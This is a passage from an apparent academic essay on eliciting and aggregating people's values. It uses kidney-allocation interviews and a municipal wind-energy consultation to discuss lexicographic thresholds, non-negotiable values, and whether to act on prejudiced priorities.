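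Thresholds cause trouble for weights rather than for rankings. Half of the people interviewed used cut-offs or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't express. One put years of life first and looked at dependants only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means a difference of less than five years, and there are three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
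| B | 17 | 1 |
| C | 14 | 2 |

By this rule, B beats A and C beats B, because the years are close and the patient with more dependants wins. But A beats C, because six years is too large a difference to ignore. No set of weights can reproduce these three choices, because a weighted total that puts C above B and B above A must also put C above A. The participant still clearly ranks years first and dependants second, and someone who followed the rule strictly would give the same answers every day. A researcher who looked only at prediction errors might conclude that this person was careless.

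Some people refuse to trade one value for another. Raz argues that refusing to put a price on a friendship is part of being a friend. A resident might likewise refuse to trade away the view from the village churchyard, but happily accept turbines along the motorway for a small discount. Ranking landscape first would exaggerate how much she cares about it in general, while ranking it third would miss her refusal. Keswani and colleagues make a related point about fairness, which some people can treat as a fixed constraint and others as one adjustable consideration.

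It is better to record a person's refusal to trade away a value separately, as a rule with a stated scope, and to check the plans against it before weighing anything. Because refusing also puts the person in a strong bargaining position, the organisers should ask about specific cases, including one where the loss is tiny and the gain is large. If the person would accept that trade, the value is a very high priority for them rather than an absolute limit.

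### From what people prioritise to what a system should do

An estimate could meet all four standards and still only describe what a resident prioritises. Liscio and colleagues place value estimation in descriptive ethics, which studies the principles people follow, and distinguish it from theories of how people ought to act. Suppose most residents of a municipality rank cost above landscape. Concluding that the municipality should build the cheapest plan requires a further premise, such as that the municipality should follow its residents' priorities on energy.

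There are good arguments for that premise. Residents will pay for the plan and live with it, and they are entitled to a say even when experts would choose differently. But the plan also affects people outside the consultation, and someone has to decide whether the values of a resident who lives beside the turbines should get more weight than those of one who will never see them. Tzeng and Dignum call this a normative problem of social choice, which no optimisation method can solve on its own.

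Suppose a resident opposes wind turbines because she believes they make people ill, and the estimate correctly puts health first for her. If she is wrong about the turbines, the organisers should show her the evidence and ask whether she still objects. They should not lower her weight on health, because there is nothing wrong with that priority.

Prejudice is harder to deal with because information may not change it. Another resident might rank community first and support "The residents do it themselves" because she hopes it will keep newcomers out of the village's energy cooperative. The estimate of her ranking may be accurate, stable and a good predictor of her choices. The reason not to act on it is that newcomers have as good a claim to join as she does. That is a moral argument, which more data about her values would neither support nor refute.

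A few participants in the kidney interviews suspected that they were biased, for example because being parents made them favour patients with dependants, and hoped that an AI system would be more objective. A system that predicted their choices perfectly would reproduce the bias they wanted to avoid. The values they endorse are a better guide here than their choices, although they might be wrong to consider this preference a bias, since many people think a patient's children should count.

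If organisers can discard any priority they consider prejudiced or ill-informed, the consultation becomes a formality. Before they see the results, they should state which rights and laws no majority can override. They should also give public reasons whenever they depart from what residents want, and leave the estimates unchanged. If an analyst quietly lowers the weight of a value she disapproves of, the result will still look like a measurement, and residents will have no way to object to her decision.
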